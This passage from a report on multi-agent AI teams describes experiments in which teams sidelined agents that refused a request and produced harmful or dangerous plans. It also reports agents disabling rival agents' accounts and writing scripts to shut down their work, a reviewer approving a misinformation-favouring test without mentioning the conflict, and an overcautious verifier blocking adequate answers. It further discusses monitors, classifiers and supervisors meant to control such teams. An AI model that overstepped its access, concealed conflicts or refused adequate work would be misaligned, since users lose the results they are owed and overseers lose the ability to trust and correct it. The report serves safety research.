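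Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a difference between the group's choice and its members' initial preferences, not a departure from human values. Choosing a word is also much simpler than judging a policy. When agents could add short explanations, new preferences still appeared and grew stronger with group size, but the researchers have not yet thoroughly tested whether reversals also occur in that setting. These results show at least that a safety test with three agents may not predict how a thousand copies of the same agent will behave.

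### When the boldest proposal wins

A group can drift without anyone changing their mind if it stops listening to its more cautious members. On the consultancy teams, some agents objected to a request or refused to work on it. The others stopped emailing them and passed their work to those still taking part, so the final writer received material mainly from agents that had gone along with the request.

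A team that carries on without the agents that refuse can often comply with a harmful request even when each agent has a strong tendency to refuse. Suppose each of eight agents refuses 80% of the time. The team fails to produce a proposal only when all eight refuse, so if their decisions are independent, it complies 83% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent. Copies of one model would often refuse together, so the real difference should be smaller.

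Choosing among finished proposals has a similar effect. Suppose 5% of an agent's plans for the main street remove the permit bays, and these plans have the highest projected sales. If ten agents each write a plan independently and the program picks the one with the highest projected sales, it will pick a plan that removes the bays 40% of the time. A group's higher coverage comes from the same formula, so a group that is more likely to find a rare good idea is also more likely to find a rare unacceptable one. A judge that looks only at sales can't tell them apart.

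Shen and colleagues found that a wider range of approaches came with misconduct in the sepsis task, where agents wrote instructions for a language model that decided whom to treat. Teams produced both the cheapest treatment programs and the most dangerous ones. Single agents mostly gave the model instructions without examples. With the later Opus 4.5, this usually led the model to treat everyone. Teams tried more varied approaches, such as adding examples of earlier patients. With Opus 4.5, this let the program treat patients more selectively, which saved money but missed more cases.

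Breadth explains the news task less well. In that task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines. Most of the teams (37 of 50) settled on the same approach, relying on the language model alone.

Anderson suggests that groups may also select for ambitious goals, because an agent with a larger goal needs more help and so has more reason to recruit others. This is speculative, and the Hugging Face attack gives it mixed support. The agents there looked for help after getting stuck, but they still had the modest goal of passing a test.

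### How general are these results?

Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far teams differed from single agents when both scores run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
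| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The ethics gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in two of the three settings, but the teams also lost nearly all of their business advantage there. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. There were also rare failures that the averages don't show, in which Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores on requests about a car plant and an election campaign.

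Sonnet 4 showed gaps between teams and single agents similar to Opus 4.1's, but the GPT models mostly did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, so a team's score had little room to fall. GPT-5-mini teams did worse at business than single agents, partly because their members often failed to send or format emails correctly. The ethics scores also measured GPT models against Anthropic's standard. When the researchers switched to criteria from OpenAI's published guidelines, they found differences in only some scenarios.

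These were also working teams rather than debates. In an ordinary peer debate, every agent sees the whole question and all the answers, so no agent can exclude an objector from the discussion, and some of the consultancy's problems are avoided. But the majority can still outvote an objection, and the agent that writes the summary can omit it. Judgments also shifted in the moral dilemma experiments, which were much closer to peer debate.

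Tests of 2026 models show that agents can also cause harm when each follows its own instructions too faithfully. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to shut down one another's work.

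The outcome of these conflicts depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had explained their conflicting instructions and asked a human to step in. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Mythos agents sometimes locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so more capable models weren't always more peaceful.

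In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Each tried to get its own jobs accepted by checking for free space up to 30 times a second, which would have caused little trouble if only one agent had done it. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

### Do groups drift over long tasks?

A group of agents that works for weeks has more time to drift from its instructions. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that, in 847 simulated workflows, agents began to drift after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 51% of their tasks, compared with 87% for stable ones. These figures, and the large benefits reported for three remedies, depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they don't show how much real agents drift. The study does suggest ways to measure drift, such as counting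 how often people have to correct the system.

There is better evidence that a role can distract an agent from the team's task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that searched for information to answer questions. In one example, a verifier kept rejecting answers that were good enough because it gave too much weight to its own goal of admitting only answers beyond doubt. The searchers had to keep revising their work, which can turn a success into a failure. The verifier drifted from a task rather than an ethical rule, but this kind of drift also begins with an agent that takes its own role too seriously.

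### Why review failed

Review didn't reliably catch conflicts between the software agents' work. A coding agent needed another agent's approval to finish a subtask, but reviewers typically ran the existing tests and didn't check whether the new work fitted their own. In one news run, an agent devised a test that favoured misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced ranking, but approved the test without mentioning the conflict.

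Shen and colleagues think reviewers may make matters worse, because each agent can assume that someone else is responsible for ethics. They report that simple review steps did not close the gap between teams and single agents, but this doesn't show that review widened it. On the consultancy teams, agents often responded to a doubtful proposal by adding warnings, so the final report contained both the harmful advice and a warning about it.

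Even so, some agents did notice the problems. This supports the idea that agents with different roles can correct one another, if the group must respond to objections. By the same arithmetic as for coverage, if five independent agents each have a 30% chance of noticing that a plan breaks a rule, there is an 83% chance that at least one notices but only a 16% chance that a majority do. Letting any agent stop a plan would therefore catch far more violations than a majority vote.

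It would also stop more good plans. If each agent wrongly objects to 5% of acceptable plans, at least one of the five objects 23% of the time. The overcautious verifier shows this is a real risk. A council could instead let any agent send a plan to a human official, who would decide whether the objection is justified.

These figures assume that the agents notice different things. In an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 copies of a model independently gave their part of a software project the same name, so a second copy may well overlook what the first one missed. Anderson recommends monitors that run on a different model, ideally from a different family. The other agents also have to take the reviewer's findings into account. When Anthropic gave four agents facts that pointed to the right choice only in combination, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with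 17% to 36% for the other models.

The mix of agents also affects how a group behaves. Shen and colleagues told some consultancy agents to ignore ethics and varied their share across 90 differently organised teams. Teams with more ordinary agents wrote more ethical proposals, but even a few agents told to ignore ethics lowered a team's ethics score without a proportionate gain in business value. The team's structure had much less effect than its mix of agents.

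### Keeping the rule with the work

A designer can also try to keep the rule from getting lost. Shen and colleagues suggest constraints that apply to the whole organisation and separate monitoring agents, but leave both for future research. For the main street plan, the manager could copy "keep the permit bays" into every subtask, and a final reviewer could compare the finished plan with the council's original request. This should help against omissions, but would help less against agents that know the rule and have persuaded themselves not to follow it.

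Shen, Gong and colleagues tested a supervisor that can step in while a team is still working. It quickly judges whether an intervention could change the outcome and, if so, reasons at greater length about what to tell the team. The researchers trained it by comparing how tasks went from the same point with and without an intervention. In a team with five roles, the trained supervisor raised performance by 5.34 points, while an untrained one lowered it. Just telling another model to keep the team on track may therefore do harm. The researchers measured success at finding answers, so it is not yet known whether the method would also keep a team following an ethical rule.

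Other safeguards limit what agents can do, whatever they decide. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in computer-checkable form in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

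Mathematics suits this way of working because a program can check each part against an exact statement, no matter who wrote it or why. In an earlier version of the project, agents lost track of the state of the work until they moved to a platform that linked every statement to the smaller ones it depended on. A similar record could link each part of a street plan to the rules it must respect. But the classifier and the monitor would need some understanding of ethics to stop a consultancy from recommending unfair loans, since writing that recommendation requires no forbidden command.

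*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent conformity and collusion-like behaviour on their own. Developers therefore need to test the whole group with the size, roles and models they intend to use. For the main street, they could give the team several trial requests in which the most profitable plan removes the permit bays, and compare how often the team's plans keep the bays with how often a single agent's plans do.
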